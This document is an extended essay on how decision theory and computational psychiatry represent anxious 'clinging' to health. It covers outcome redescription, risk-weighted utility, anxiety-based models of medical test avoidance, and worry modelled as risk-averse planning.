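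Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either of them. If the outcomes specify only who gets the treat, the coin toss can't have a higher expected utility than the better of the two direct gifts. Schwarz thinks it absurd to call her irrational for valuing fairness, so the outcomes should include how the child came to get the treat. Schwarz treats Allais's problem similarly. People who avoid the risky option may fear the frustration of ending up with nothing, but someone might choose the same way on her deathbed, when the money will go to her children and she won't be there to feel frustrated. She dislikes having taken an avoidable risk, and the description of the outcome can include that too.

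If we can redescribe the options whenever someone makes an odd choice, no choice can conflict with the theory. Howard Raiffa complained that, after such treatment of Allais's problem, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky thought that without constraints on redescription the theory would be empty, both as a description of people and as a standard for them. Schwarz answers that many respectable scientific theories are also untestable in isolation, and that we often have independent evidence of what people want. For example, we know that players at the world chess championship want to win, so if one of them throws away a game, we don't have to suppose that they wanted to lose.

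Philosophers have proposed different principles for when a new description of an outcome is legitimate. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on risk, draws two other principles from James Dreier and Philip Pettit. Dreier's requires that the person actually have a preference between the outcomes, and Pettit's requires that they differ in some property that she wants or wants to avoid. These principles might lead to different conclusions about the searcher. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer a cancer diagnosis after a sleepless night of research to the same diagnosis after a good night's sleep, so Broome's principle probably rules out the distinction. Dreier's allows it if she has that preference, which he suggests finding out by asking people.

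Baccelli and Mongin (2021) find these limits insufficient in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* They point out that "rational" in Broome's principle might mean either that a preference merely fits the person's other attitudes or that the preference is itself sensible. Asking people is also difficult, because someone can say she would have regretted a choice without knowing whether she distinguishes outcomes exactly as the theorist does. They would rather have the theorist apply a new description everywhere and see what follows.

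When they do this for Allais's problem, the familiar explanation from regret fails. Regret compares what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. The change to tickets 35 to 100 affected both options equally, so the possible regrets are the same in both versions and can't explain why she switches. Disappointment can, because it compares what she got with what she could have expected from her own option. Option two pays $2,409 on average in the original version and $825 in the changed one, so winning nothing is much more disappointing in the original. But this explanation lets the value of one ticket depend on what the others pay, which the independence axiom was meant to rule out.

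Likewise, if the anxious person searches because she wants relief, she should be just as willing to get it from a walk or a sleeping pill that works as well, and she should stop when searching makes her feel worse. If neither is true, "relief" is just a name for whatever keeps her searching.

Schwarz admits that richer outcomes can also make the von Neumann–Morgenstern method unusable. Suppose the anxious person cares about leaving nothing to chance. To measure how much, we would have to offer her a gamble with "health, with nothing left to chance" as one of the prizes, and no such gamble is possible. Schwarz notes that Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by using preferences between arbitrary propositions instead of gambles, but such preferences are even further removed from anything people actually choose.

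### Mental states or patterns of choice

Hausman holds that preferences are judgements, while many economists hold that they are only patterns of choice. Which view is right determines whether a finer ranking tells us anything about the searcher's mind. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the economists are right, even for those who want to explain choices psychologically.

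In Thoma's main example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, when both were available on both days. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, he would have to describe the options in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting and how much tea is left. She then prefers one option, described at length, to another, but this preference doesn't explain her choice. Thoma compares it to a child swapping cards with pictures of mythical creatures. If we know only that the child prefers the new card, with all its features, to the old one, we can't tell whether the child chose it because of any given feature or in spite of it. Ordinary explanations are better because they mention simpler and more general desires, such as wanting to be calm at meetings.

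The searcher's ranking has the same limitation. Suppose she ranks a night of frightened searching above a night of sleep. Her fear may have driven her to search, or she may have searched for the sake of something else and put up with the fear. The ranking is compatible with both explanations, and the dispute about clinging is largely about which one is true.

On the economists' view, a ranking doesn't describe desire, so Carlsmith's complaint applies only to people who read it as if it did. Thoma adds that a half-awake person making coffee has probably formed no attitude to the fully described outcome, though her choices may be consistent. On Hausman's view, the complaint does apply to rankings. The two views can also describe the same night in opposite ways. Suppose the searcher regularly stays up but judges that going to bed would be better, all things considered. On Hausman's view she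 prefers sleep and is acting against her preference, but if preferences are patterns of choice, she prefers to search.

A more general formal theory can include some of what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which a person's preferences depend on the properties she perceives in each option in a given context. The searcher might see "one more page" as a chance of safety at three in the morning and as a waste of time at noon. The framework would represent clinging by its effect on what she notices, but would not explain what causes that effect.

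### Bad, worse, and the direction of a desire

A ranking has no zero, however fine it is. Suppose one woman's utilities for health, early-treated cancer and late-found cancer are 100, 60 and 0, and another's are 0, −40 and −100. These numbers don't show that the first woman regards health as a prize and the second regards cancer as a threat, because the second set is just the first with 100 subtracted from each number. The two women would accept exactly the same gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that two people could agree in every preference even if the options range from a living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

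A ranking can therefore express that one outcome is worse than another, but not that either is bad. It also can't distinguish avoidance from approach, if avoidance means wanting to be rid of what is bad and approach means wanting what is good. A theorist can add a zero point by treating some outcome, such as the status quo, as neutral, but the preferences alone don't determine which outcome is neutral.

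Yet people's choices seem to depend on where they set the zero point between gains and losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people tend to gamble on a small chance of a gain but avoid a small chance of a loss, and do the opposite when the chances are large. Stefánsson and Bradley point out in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) that no utility function can reconcile this pattern with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. So approach and avoidance may differ in choice as well as in feeling, although the standard theory cannot represent the difference.

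An ordinary ranking can sometimes express the difference between fleeing one thing and seeking another. Suppose a straight road runs ten miles from a place you fear to a place you long for. Between the two, every step away from one is a step towards the other, so a person who is fleeing and a person who is seeking would rank all the positions in the same order. On an open plain, their rankings would differ. The points ten miles from the feared place form a circle, and someone who only wants to get away would rank them all equally, even though one is the longed-for place and another is twenty miles from it. With more dimensions, there are more ways to be equally far from what one fears.

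Most important choices have many dimensions. A woman who has recovered from cancer might organise her life around avoiding a relapse, or around the things she wanted to live for. She would go to her check-ups either way. But many different lives would keep her equally safe from a relapse, and some of them leave out almost everything else she cares about. If she is indifferent between all these equally safe lives, her ranking differs from that of someone who wants to get back to her garden and her friends. This gives the preference theorist some support, since part of what looks like a fearful manner of wanting health may be a difference in what the person wants.

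### Infinite badness

Carlsmith remarks in *On clinging* that people sometimes seem to treat an outcome as infinitely bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the continuity axiom fails if an outcome is infinitely bad. If late-found cancer were infinitely bad for the person in the cancer example, no chance of health short of certainty would compensate her for risking it, so she would have no tipping point such as 60%.

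Simply giving late-found cancer a utility of minus infinity has an absurd result. Any option with some chance of that outcome would also have an expected utility of minus infinity. Doctors sometimes miss tumours, so a person who dreaded late-found cancer infinitely would have no reason to see a doctor promptly about a lump rather than ignore it.

A lexicographic ranking avoids this. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The person compares her options by their chance of late-found cancer and considers everything else only to break ties. She will see the doctor, but she will also give up any amount of sleep, money or friendship to reduce the chance by one in a billion. A desire that is merely very strong doesn't require such sacrifices. If late-found cancer were a million points worse than early-treated cancer, reducing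 its chance by one in a million would be worth one point, and giving up two points' worth of sleep to do so would leave her worse off.

Real searchers don't seem to have such a ranking. Someone who did would have to refuse every glass of wine and every hour in the sun that added anything to her risk, and she would have to stop searching and go to bed if losing sleep raised it at all. The all-night searcher usually treats one danger this way for one night and accepts others without noticing them.

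Some philosophers defend lexicographic rankings as a way of being cautious about catastrophes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2024 that such rankings become hypersensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, and defenders of the rankings replied in 2025. Cancer comes in degrees, so if only late-found cancer has absolute priority, avoiding a tumour just past the threshold for "late" outweighs everything else in life, while avoiding one just short of it does not.

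It might be more accurate to give the searcher one ranking at night and another by day. Decision theorists discuss the similar case of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will make him want to stay with them. An anxious person who gives her phone to her husband at ten in the evening does much the same. Each ranking may describe her well while it lasts, but neither shows which of the two she wants to act on. Some philosophers would express that preference with a ranking of rankings.

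Giving up completeness addresses a different problem, since both people in the lump case can compare health, early-treated cancer and late-found cancer without difficulty. It helps when someone can't compare two things, such as the pyramids and the panda. We can then represent her by a set of utility functions, some of which rank the pyramids higher and some the panda. The set describes which comparisons she has settled, but not how firmly or anxiously she holds a value.

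### Risk as a precedent

Decision theorists have argued at length about whether choice depends on something besides beliefs and utilities. On the standard theory, someone who prefers $50 for certain to a coin toss for $100 must get less utility from the second $50 than from the first. Bengt Hansson illustrates what is odd about this with a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves and turns down a coin toss that would leave him with either three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler is averse to risk, but he replies that he just has no use for the extra copies. The standard theory would represent him in the same way as someone who refused the gamble because she hates gambling.

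Buchak separates the two reasons by adding a third function, the risk function r. Suppose an option's possible outcomes are ordered from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) shows that ordinary expected utility equals the utility of the worst outcome plus each further improvement in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak applies r to those probabilities. In the form given in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, the value of an option is the sum of r(Pᵢ)(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), with u(x₀) set to zero. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r curves upwards, chances of doing better than the worst outcome count for less, and the person is risk-averse.

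In an example by Stefánsson and Bradley, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs and value money in the same way, but Ann would pay up to $5 for a coin toss between $10 and nothing, while Bob would pay at most $3. If each dollar is worth the same to them, we can represent Ann by r(0.5) = 0.5 and Bob by r(0.5) = 0.3. The function can also explain Allais's problem. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to someone, and her r(p) is p to the power 1.2. In the original version, the certain $2,400 is worth 2,400 to her and the risky option about 2,398, so she chooses the certain $2,400. In the changed version, the $2,400 option is worth about 658 and the $2,500 option about 661, so she chooses the $2,500 option.

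The risk function is a third factor alongside beliefs and the strength of desires, as clinging is on Carlsmith's account. Buchak holds that it represents neither a belief nor a desire, since it measures how a person "structures the potential realizations of some of his aims".

Stefánsson and Bradley accept that risk aversion isn't a desire about money, but they still count it as a desire. On a common view, which Buchak shares, a desire is an attitude that people try to make the world fit. Bob tries to make the world fit his caution by refusing some bets and hedging others. He wants his chances spread evenly, so that he gets something tolerable whatever happens. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore keep a single desire function and apply it to chances as well as ordinary outcomes.

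Stefánsson and Bradley can also explain a preference that Buchak's theory doesn't cover. Imagine two coins, one you know is fair and one you know has either two heads or two tails, though you don't know which. Most people are equally confident of heads with either coin, but would pay more to bet on the fair one. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value because the probabilities and prizes are the same. Stefánsson and Bradley can say that people desire a chance of one half more than a chance that is already zero or one. The lump is more like the second coin, since it either is cancer or isn't. A person who especially dislikes this kind of uncertainty might pay a good deal for an early test, even if she had no unusual fear of cancer.

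Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Schwarz would likewise keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put any constraints on the utility function. Easwaran (2026) instead extends Buchak's approach in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. But if Pettigrew is right, choices alone can't show whether caution is a separate attitude or a desire about chances. Deciding between these explanations requires other evidence, such as what the person is trying to bring about.

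By that standard, clinging is harder than risk aversion to classify as a desire. Bob arranges his affairs to suit his caution and may be content with it. The searcher may also want her chances arranged in a certain way, with no uncertainty left by morning. But she doesn't try to make herself cling to this, and would often be glad to stop. If she stopped clinging and still accepted the same risks to her health, her desires about chances would apparently also be unchanged.

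## Models of choice that include anxiety

A night of dread is bad in itself, whatever the lump turns out to be, but the cancer example so far includes no number for it. Formal models include anxiety in two ways. Economists mostly treat it as an outcome that people dislike and take into account when they choose. Researchers in computational psychiatry, who study mental disorders with models of learning and planning, treat worry as part of how people work out what to do. If the economists are right, the anxious person in the lump case may simply have one more thing she wants to avoid. But she might want the same things as the calm person and still differ in how she plans, if worry is a kind of planning.

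### Feelings as outcomes

In ordinary expected utility theory, a person's belief that she has a 10% chance of cancer lowers the expected utility of her options but doesn't make tonight any worse for her. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy changed this in 2001 with psychological expected utility theory, in which people also have preferences over their states of mind while they wait to learn an outcome. How someone feels on Tuesday depends on what she expects to hear on Friday, and she takes that feeling into account when deciding what to find out. The independence axiom still holds, but it now applies to gambles over states of mind. This is a form of redescription, though a fairly disciplined one, because the theorist has to specify how the feeling depends on the belief.

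Suppose a woman thinks the probability p that she has cancer is 0.1, and she can take a conclusive test. If her anxiety comes from not knowing, we might say it lowers her utility by 100p(1 − p) points. This loss is zero when she is sure either way and highest when p is one half. At p = 0.1 it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. After the test p is either 0 or 1, so the loss is zero whatever the result, and the test raises her expected utility by 9 even if it doesn't affect her treatment.

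Another woman doesn't mind uncertainty much but can't bear to expect the worst. Her anxiety lowers her utility by 100p² points, where p is the probability she assigns to having cancer. She loses 1 point at 10% and 100 points if she is certain. The same test gives her a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 100 points. Her expected loss is 10 points with the test and 1 without it, so the test lowers her expected utility by 9.

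Both women assign the same numbers to the health outcomes. In the previous section, seeing the doctor was worth 95 and putting it off was worth 90. Suppose the doctor can settle the matter on the spot. After we subtract anxiety, going is worth 95 to the first woman and putting it off is worth 81. For the second, going is worth 85 and putting it off is worth 89. So the first woman makes the appointment and the second stays at home.

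The difference comes from how anxiety varies with p. News may raise or lower a person's estimate, but she can't expect it to do either on average, so if anxiety rose in proportion to p, news would leave her expected anxiety unchanged. When anxiety rises faster and faster, as 100p² does, bad news adds more anxiety than good news removes. When it rises more and more slowly and then falls, as 100p(1 − p) does, she can expect any news to reduce her anxiety. The expected increase and decrease are both 9 because the two formulas add up to 100p, and no test can change the average of 100p.

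### Why people refuse to find out

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, used Caplin and Leahy's theory to explain why patients avoid doctors. The patient in this model can learn her diagnosis for free and then choose a treatment to suit it. How she feels now depends on how healthy she expects to be later. She is information-averse if she dislikes bad news more than she likes good news, and she then stays away from the doctor when

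u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l]).

Here s is the best health that the diagnosis allows, l is the health she loses by choosing a treatment without knowing the diagnosis, E is an average over the diagnoses she thinks possible, and u turns expected health into present feeling. The left side is the emotional harm of finding out, and the right side is the benefit of better treatment. For the second woman above, the two sides are 9 and 5.

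Kőszegi proves that, in this model, anxiety keeps patients away from the doctor only when a symptom is serious. If the news can change a patient's expectations only slightly, her possible relief and her possible distress almost cancel out, so she decides based on the benefit of the right treatment. A woman might therefore be too afraid to have a lump examined, yet readily see a doctor about an equally annoying inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer. Under some further conditions, a patient goes either to the best doctor or to none, and never picks a bad one in order to learn less. This kind of anxiety can't explain why people neglect sunscreen, since they don't have to learn anything about their health to put it on.

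The medical studies that Kőszegi cites show how common avoidance is. Among people at high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, 40% declined a genetic test, and in a similar study of colon cancer 57% declined to hear their results, although the results were free, immediate and anonymous. A meta-analysis of 12 studies found that 34% of women with symptoms of breast cancer waited three months or more before seeking help. Women whose symptoms were getting worse waited longer than those whose symptoms were stable or disappearing. The strength of their desire for health can't easily explain this, since they had more to gain by going. Kőszegi thinks fear is a very plausible explanation but doesn't claim that these findings confirm the model's particular assumptions.

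*Association of cancer worry and perceived risk with doctor avoidance* (2014) compared worry with belief more directly, using a US survey. Among people aged 50 and over, worry about cancer predicted avoiding the doctor, but the perceived chance of getting it did not. Among younger people the pattern was the opposite. So beliefs about risk don't seem to explain avoidance in the older group. But the worriers may also have had a stronger desire not to have cancer, and a question about worry doesn't separate the strength of that desire from the way a person holds it.

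Models of this kind mostly support the explanation from an additional desire. Both women want health equally, and each also wants to avoid a certain feeling. There is some reason to call the shape of the anxiety term a manner of holding, since it describes how a person takes the uncertainty about something she wants. But in the model she foresees her anxiety and weighs it against other things, much as she would a headache. The anxiety never interferes with the weighing, whereas clinging, as Carlsmith describes it, does.

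The models are also much better at explaining why people seek or refuse a test than why they search fruitlessly. Suppose the woman who hates not knowing finds a web page that will move her estimate to either 5% or 15%. Her anxiety, now 9 points, will become either 4.75 or 12.75, which averages 8.75, so the page is worth a quarter of a point to her. She might sensibly read several such pages. But all her reading together can't be expected to gain her more than 9 points, and a page she has already read gains her nothing, so under these models she has no reason to read the same three pages until dawn.

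### Huntington's disease and chosen beliefs

Kőszegi assumes that patients judge their risk correctly. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that people at risk of Huntington's disease often misjudge their risk. The disease gradually destroys control of movement and thought, usually from early middle age, and has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and since 1993 they have been able to find out for certain from a blood test whether they carry it.

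The data come from an observational study of 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they enrolled. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months for up to ten years. Fewer than 10% took a predictive test in that time, and those with emerging symptoms were more likely to take one. Examiners recorded how confident they were that each person had the disease, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Untested people whose examiners were at least 99% confident put their own chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them saw no chance at all.

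Many participants may just have failed to recognise their symptoms, since the examiners didn't share their ratings and the average estimate of 52% is close to the risk that everyone in the study knew they had from birth. But this can't explain an estimate of zero, or how people planned their lives. Participants who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as those who knew they didn't. People who think their chance is about half should retire at a rate somewhere in between, yet uncertain participants retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't have the gene, even when their symptoms indicated a 90% chance or more.

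Oster and colleagues explain this with a model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in which people in effect choose their beliefs. An untested person can believe that she is probably healthy and enjoy the years of waiting more, but she has to act on that belief, so she may plan badly for illness. The test would take this option away, because she couldn't unlearn a bad result. As her risk rises, her mistaken plans do more harm on average, and the test becomes more attractive.

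Both the model of chosen beliefs and Kőszegi's model can explain why people test more as their risk rises. In Kőszegi's model, if anxiety takes away 100p² points at risk p, a conclusive test takes away an average of 25 points at a 50% risk, 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%, so willingness to test would also increase with symptoms. The optimistic beliefs, however, favour the model of chosen beliefs.

In that model, an additional desire to feel better while waiting produces a difference in belief. This complicates the lump case, because the calm person might be calm for the same reason. She may say that she accepts the risk while quietly assuming that the lump is benign. To find out, we would have to ask for her estimate and also see whether she plans as if it were true, for instance by keeping the week after the appointment free.

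### Attention and temptation

In the models above, a person's anxiety depends only on what she believes. But the same 10% chance can trouble her at night and hardly bother her during a busy morning. Russell Golman and George Loewenstein's theory of information gaps allows for this. A gap opens when someone becomes aware of a question she can't answer, and the more attention she pays to it, the more her feelings about it count. Questions attract attention when they are important or surprising, or when something brings them to mind. People may seek an answer out of curiosity, or avoid one because hearing it would make them think about something painful.

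We can add this to the example by multiplying the points lost to anxiety by a number for attention. If the number is 1 at midnight and 0.1 at work, the first woman loses 9 points to uncertainty at midnight and 0.9 at work, though her belief, her desire for health and her dislike of uncertainty haven't changed. Attention is therefore closer to a manner of holding a value than anything in Kőszegi's model. The match is incomplete, because Carlsmith's calm person can attend fully to the danger and still not cling, whereas this woman could find relief only by turning her attention elsewhere or getting an answer.

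People disagree about what attention does to feelings. Demircioglu, Dawson and Johnson (2024), in *Intuitive Theories of Cognition on Affect and Risk Preferences*, asked 242 people to imagine waiting a month to learn the result of a risky $1,000 investment. Those who expected to think about it constantly also expected to feel more anxious (a correlation of 0.59) and slightly more excited (0.21). Those who expected to keep checking an app for news also predicted more of both feelings. In a second study, 145 people judged how imaginary investors would feel. The largest group, 45%, thought that paying more attention would make both optimists and pessimists feel worse on balance, while 32% thought it would make optimists feel better and pessimists worse. Both studies recorded predictions rather than actual feelings, but if many people expect checking to make them feel worse, expected relief can't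 explain all compulsive checking.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 theory can describe a person who searches even though she would rather not. It models her preferences over menus, the sets of options she might later face, instead of over single options. If she expects to be tempted, she may prefer a shorter menu, whereas a person who feels no temptation never minds an extra option because she can ignore it. Each option has two numbers, u for how good she thinks it is and v for how tempting it is. She chooses the option with the highest u + v, and the value of the menu to her is that total minus the highest v on the menu.

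Suppose sleep has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and searching has a u of 4. If searching has a v of 5, its total is 9, less than sleep's 10, so she sleeps, but resisting lowers the menu's value by 5, to 5. If searching has a v of 8, its total is 12, so she searches, and the menu's value is 4. A menu containing only sleep has a value of 10, so in both cases she has a reason to give up her phone for the night.

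Unlike the models of health anxiety, this theory distinguishes someone who searches out of curiosity from someone who can't stop, since the curious person would want to keep her phone. It also shows that choices can reveal some inner conflict if we observe what a person does beforehand. But v is another ranking of the same options, so the theory describes clinging as an additional desire she would prefer not to have. It doesn't explain why the search tempts her.

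### Dread, delay and probability

If dread is an outcome that people want to avoid, those who feel it more should make different choices about risks in general. Dawson and Johnson (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, using 125,026 yearly responses from 13,969 people to a British survey. Each year, respondents said whether they were better or worse off financially than a year before, and whether they expected to be better or worse off a year later. They also completed a questionnaire on psychological distress, scored from 0 to 36.

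The study compared each person's well-being in different years. On average, well-being was 0.58 points lower in years when people expected to become worse off than in years when they expected no change, and 0.09 points higher when they expected to become better off. The drop associated with dread was therefore about six times the rise associated with savouring, its pleasant counterpart. For changes that had already happened, well-being was 1.06 points lower after a loss and 0.52 points higher after a gain, a ratio of about two. Dawson and Johnson infer that dread outweighs savouring partly because losses matter about twice as much as gains, and partly because dread is itself about three times as strong an emotion as savouring.

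In their theory, a risk brings dread that lasts as long as the wait, so they predict that people prone to dread will avoid risks and want to get waiting over with. Imagine a coin toss to win or lose $100, with the result three months away. Suppose someone minds losses as much as she enjoys gains, and each month of savouring adds 5% of an outcome's value. If her dread is twice as strong as her savouring, the even chance of winning gives her $7.50 worth of savouring and the even chance of losing gives her $15 worth of dread. The toss is therefore worth −$7.50 to her, but it would be worth $0 if she learned the result at once.

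The survey found small differences in the predicted direction. People whose dread exceeded their savouring by one standard deviation more than average rated their willingness to take risks 0.13 points lower on a ten-point scale (n = 6,839) and scored about one point lower on a 100-point scale of patience (n = 4,173). Both differences shrank but remained after the researchers allowed for how strongly people reacted to actual losses. One weakness of the dread measure is that a person who already feels low may expect her finances to get worse for that reason. The survey also didn't ask how large a loss people expected, although the study controlled for changes in their circumstances over the following year.

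Delay is another difficulty for Dawson and Johnson's theory. Pruss (2021), in *behaviors that look like risk aversion*, points out that someone who avoids risks mainly to spare herself worry should be most averse to the risks that take longest to resolve, but that most people are more cautious about risks that resolve immediately. The theory could still be true of people especially prone to dread, but if Pruss is right, avoiding worry is unlikely to be the main reason people in general avoid risks.

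Strong feelings may also change how people respond to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. For a possible loss of $20, the medians were $1 and $18. People seem to have responded more to the thought of the shock than to its probability.

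An anxiety cost can't easily explain these answers. A cost proportional to p(1 − p) is the same at 1% as at 99%, so to produce both $7 and $10, avoiding a certain shock would have to be worth about $3, and avoiding a 50% chance of one about $178. It seems more likely that people reacted to the mere possibility of a shock. This resembles Carlsmith's remark that a clinging person may treat an outcome as one she must avoid no matter what.

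The evidence for this effect is weak, however. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's studies, most of 40 people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose. Klein and colleagues repeated that study with several thousand people for *Many Labs 2* (2018) and found no reversal, only a very small difference in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the study of shocks, so that result may still hold, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

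### Worry as planning for the worst

A person who lies awake thinking about a lump is partly planning. Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan, who work on computational models of the mind, treat worry as the kind of planning that suits someone who is very averse to risk. They described both worry and avoidance as optimal for people with exaggerated risk preferences in *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020), and gave a fuller version in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022).

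Their measure of risk, conditional value at risk, comes from finance. It is the average over the worst fraction α of an option's possible outcomes. If α is 1, it is the ordinary average. If α is 0.2, the person considers only the worst fifth of the possibilities, and as α approaches zero she considers only the very worst. In the cancer example, the chance of cancer is 10%, and the utilities are 100 for health, 60 for early-treated cancer and 0 for late-found cancer, leaving out the cost of the visit. If she goes to the doctor, the worst fifth of her possibilities is half early-treated cancer and half health, which averages 80. If she puts it off, the worst fifth is half late-found cancer and half health, which averages 50. Going is therefore better by 30 points, compared with 6 under the ordinary average. She plans as if the chance of cancer were 50%, though she believes it is 10%.

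Her utilities and beliefs are the same as the calm person's, and only α differs. The measure works like Buchak's risk function in this respect, and the same dispute arises over whether it represents a further desire about how chances are arranged.

Prioritised replay is a machine-learning method for planning. While an agent isn't acting, it rehearses possible steps and revises its estimates of how good each situation is, starting with the rehearsals that will most improve its later decisions. According to *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review of how animals and machines learn to avoid harm, Gagne and Dayan gave this method the goal of maximising conditional value at risk and linked the resulting rehearsals to worry and rumination. If only the worst fifth of the possibilities counts, the agent gains most by rehearsing those. A woman with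 a low α would repeatedly imagine late diagnoses and failed treatments, and rarely the far more likely case in which the lump is harmless.

Some evidence suggests that people choose in this way. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan fitted a model of this kind to existing data from a task in which people make two choices in a row. Mahajan and Seymour report that many participants were highly risk-averse according to the model. This supports the account of risk, but not yet the claim that worry is planning with a low α.

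The account also has trouble explaining why people worry about some risks and not others. If α is a stable trait, the all-night searcher should be just as cautious about driving to the appointment. If α falls at midnight when she thinks about the lump and rises again by breakfast, it describes something much more like clinging, but then we need to know what makes it fall.

An optimal planner also stops when further rehearsal wouldn't change her decisions, but the searcher keeps going. Sharp Lab, directed by the psychologist Paul Sharp, suggests in *worry as planning* that worriers may have poor control over when to plan, since they plan around threats even where doing so only harms them. The review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a relevant experiment. Participants learned how likely each of two actions was to produce a reward token and a punishment token,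 and before every trial they were told which token would count. When only rewards counted, they found it hard to ignore what they knew about punishments, and those who worried more in daily life found it harder. They had no reason to believe that the punishment token mattered on those trials, so this is some evidence against explaining worry wholly by beliefs or by planning that serves the person's goals.

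### Distrusting one's own later choices

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, trace anxiety to a false belief about the future. They observe that a danger you can avoid later is less of a threat now. Cars kill pedestrians, but someone who trusts herself to obey the traffic lights gains almost nothing by staying indoors. If she doubts that she will obey them, she comes to fear both the street and leaving the house.

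Standard models of planning assume that a person will choose the best available action at every later step. Zorowitz and colleagues instead define the value of a future situation as w times the value of the best action available there plus (1 − w) times the value of the worst. When w is 1, the person trusts herself always to choose the best action, and when w is 0, she expects always to choose the worst. Only w varies, while the immediate rewards and the way the world responds to her actions stay fixed.

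Suppose that after a bad test result a woman could accept prompt treatment, worth 60, or neglect the disease, worth 0. With w = 1 the situation is worth 60 to her, and with w = 0.5 it is worth 30. If she has to book a scan and then turn up for treatment, and a mistake at either step leads to 0, the value with w = 0.5 falls to 15. Because w applies at each step, fear spreads to situations that are far from the danger. Zorowitz and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated field with one rewarding square and one harmful one. When w is 1, every square except the harmful one has a positive value. As w falls, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square, and the simulated agent takes wider detours around it.

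They simulated experiments that others had run and collected no new data. In one, people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Anxious people tend to cash out early, and so does an agent with a low w, because it expects to pump too long if it continues. The most telling result comes from a game by Fung and colleagues in which players collect rewards while a predator approaches. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left them time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. If they had just had a stronger desire not to be caught, we would expect them to flee earlier from both.

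Zorowitz and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish their explanation from one based on attention. People planning a series of moves often reject a path that begins with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. On the attention explanation, they may stop thinking about the path once they see the loss. On Zorowitz and colleagues' explanation, they may think further but doubt that they would go on to collect the gain. Making the later gain bigger should make people more willing to accept the loss if they doubt themselves, but should have no effect if they stop thinking at the loss.

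This explanation appeals to the anxious person's beliefs about what she will do later, not to a belief that cancer is likely. She might agree with the calm person that her risk is 10% and still think that she will miss a symptom or lose her nerve before the appointment. If this explanation is right, her anxiety should fall if a clinic takes over the later steps by booking the scan and sending someone to fetch her. This would help a person with a low α less, since the worst outcomes would still be possible even if she did everything right.

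Researchers can also simulate anxious behaviour by changing the strength of a desire. A model presented at MathPsych, a conference on mathematical psychology, produced avoidance, risk aversion and exaggerated threat mainly by giving more weight to punishments. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports that people who felt more anxious during a task gave less weight to rewards relative to punishments. The correlation was only about −0.1, but it appeared in two separate samples.

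Behaviour alone may not show which of these explanations is right. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan modelled how individual mice approach an unfamiliar object. A timid mouse might believe that danger is likely, or it might have an ordinary belief and a low α, and their data could not distinguish the two. Researchers can ask people how likely they think danger is, but someone who plans for the worst may come to report that the worst is likely.

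### A different goal or a different controller

Mahajan and Seymour ask whether an anxious patient is pursuing a pathological goal or applying a bad rule of thumb to a normal one. Gagne and Dayan's model is of the first kind, since a planner with a low α has a different goal from one who maximises the ordinary average. Mahajan and Seymour's review illustrates the second kind with a model by Mahajan and colleagues in which two systems compete to control an animal's behaviour. One learns from experience which actions are rewarded. The other, the fear system, responds to threats in fixed ways, such as withdrawing. The fear system has more control when recent outcomes have been more uncertain, and it normally gives way as the animal learns what to expect. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that it may fail to do so in some anxiety disorders.

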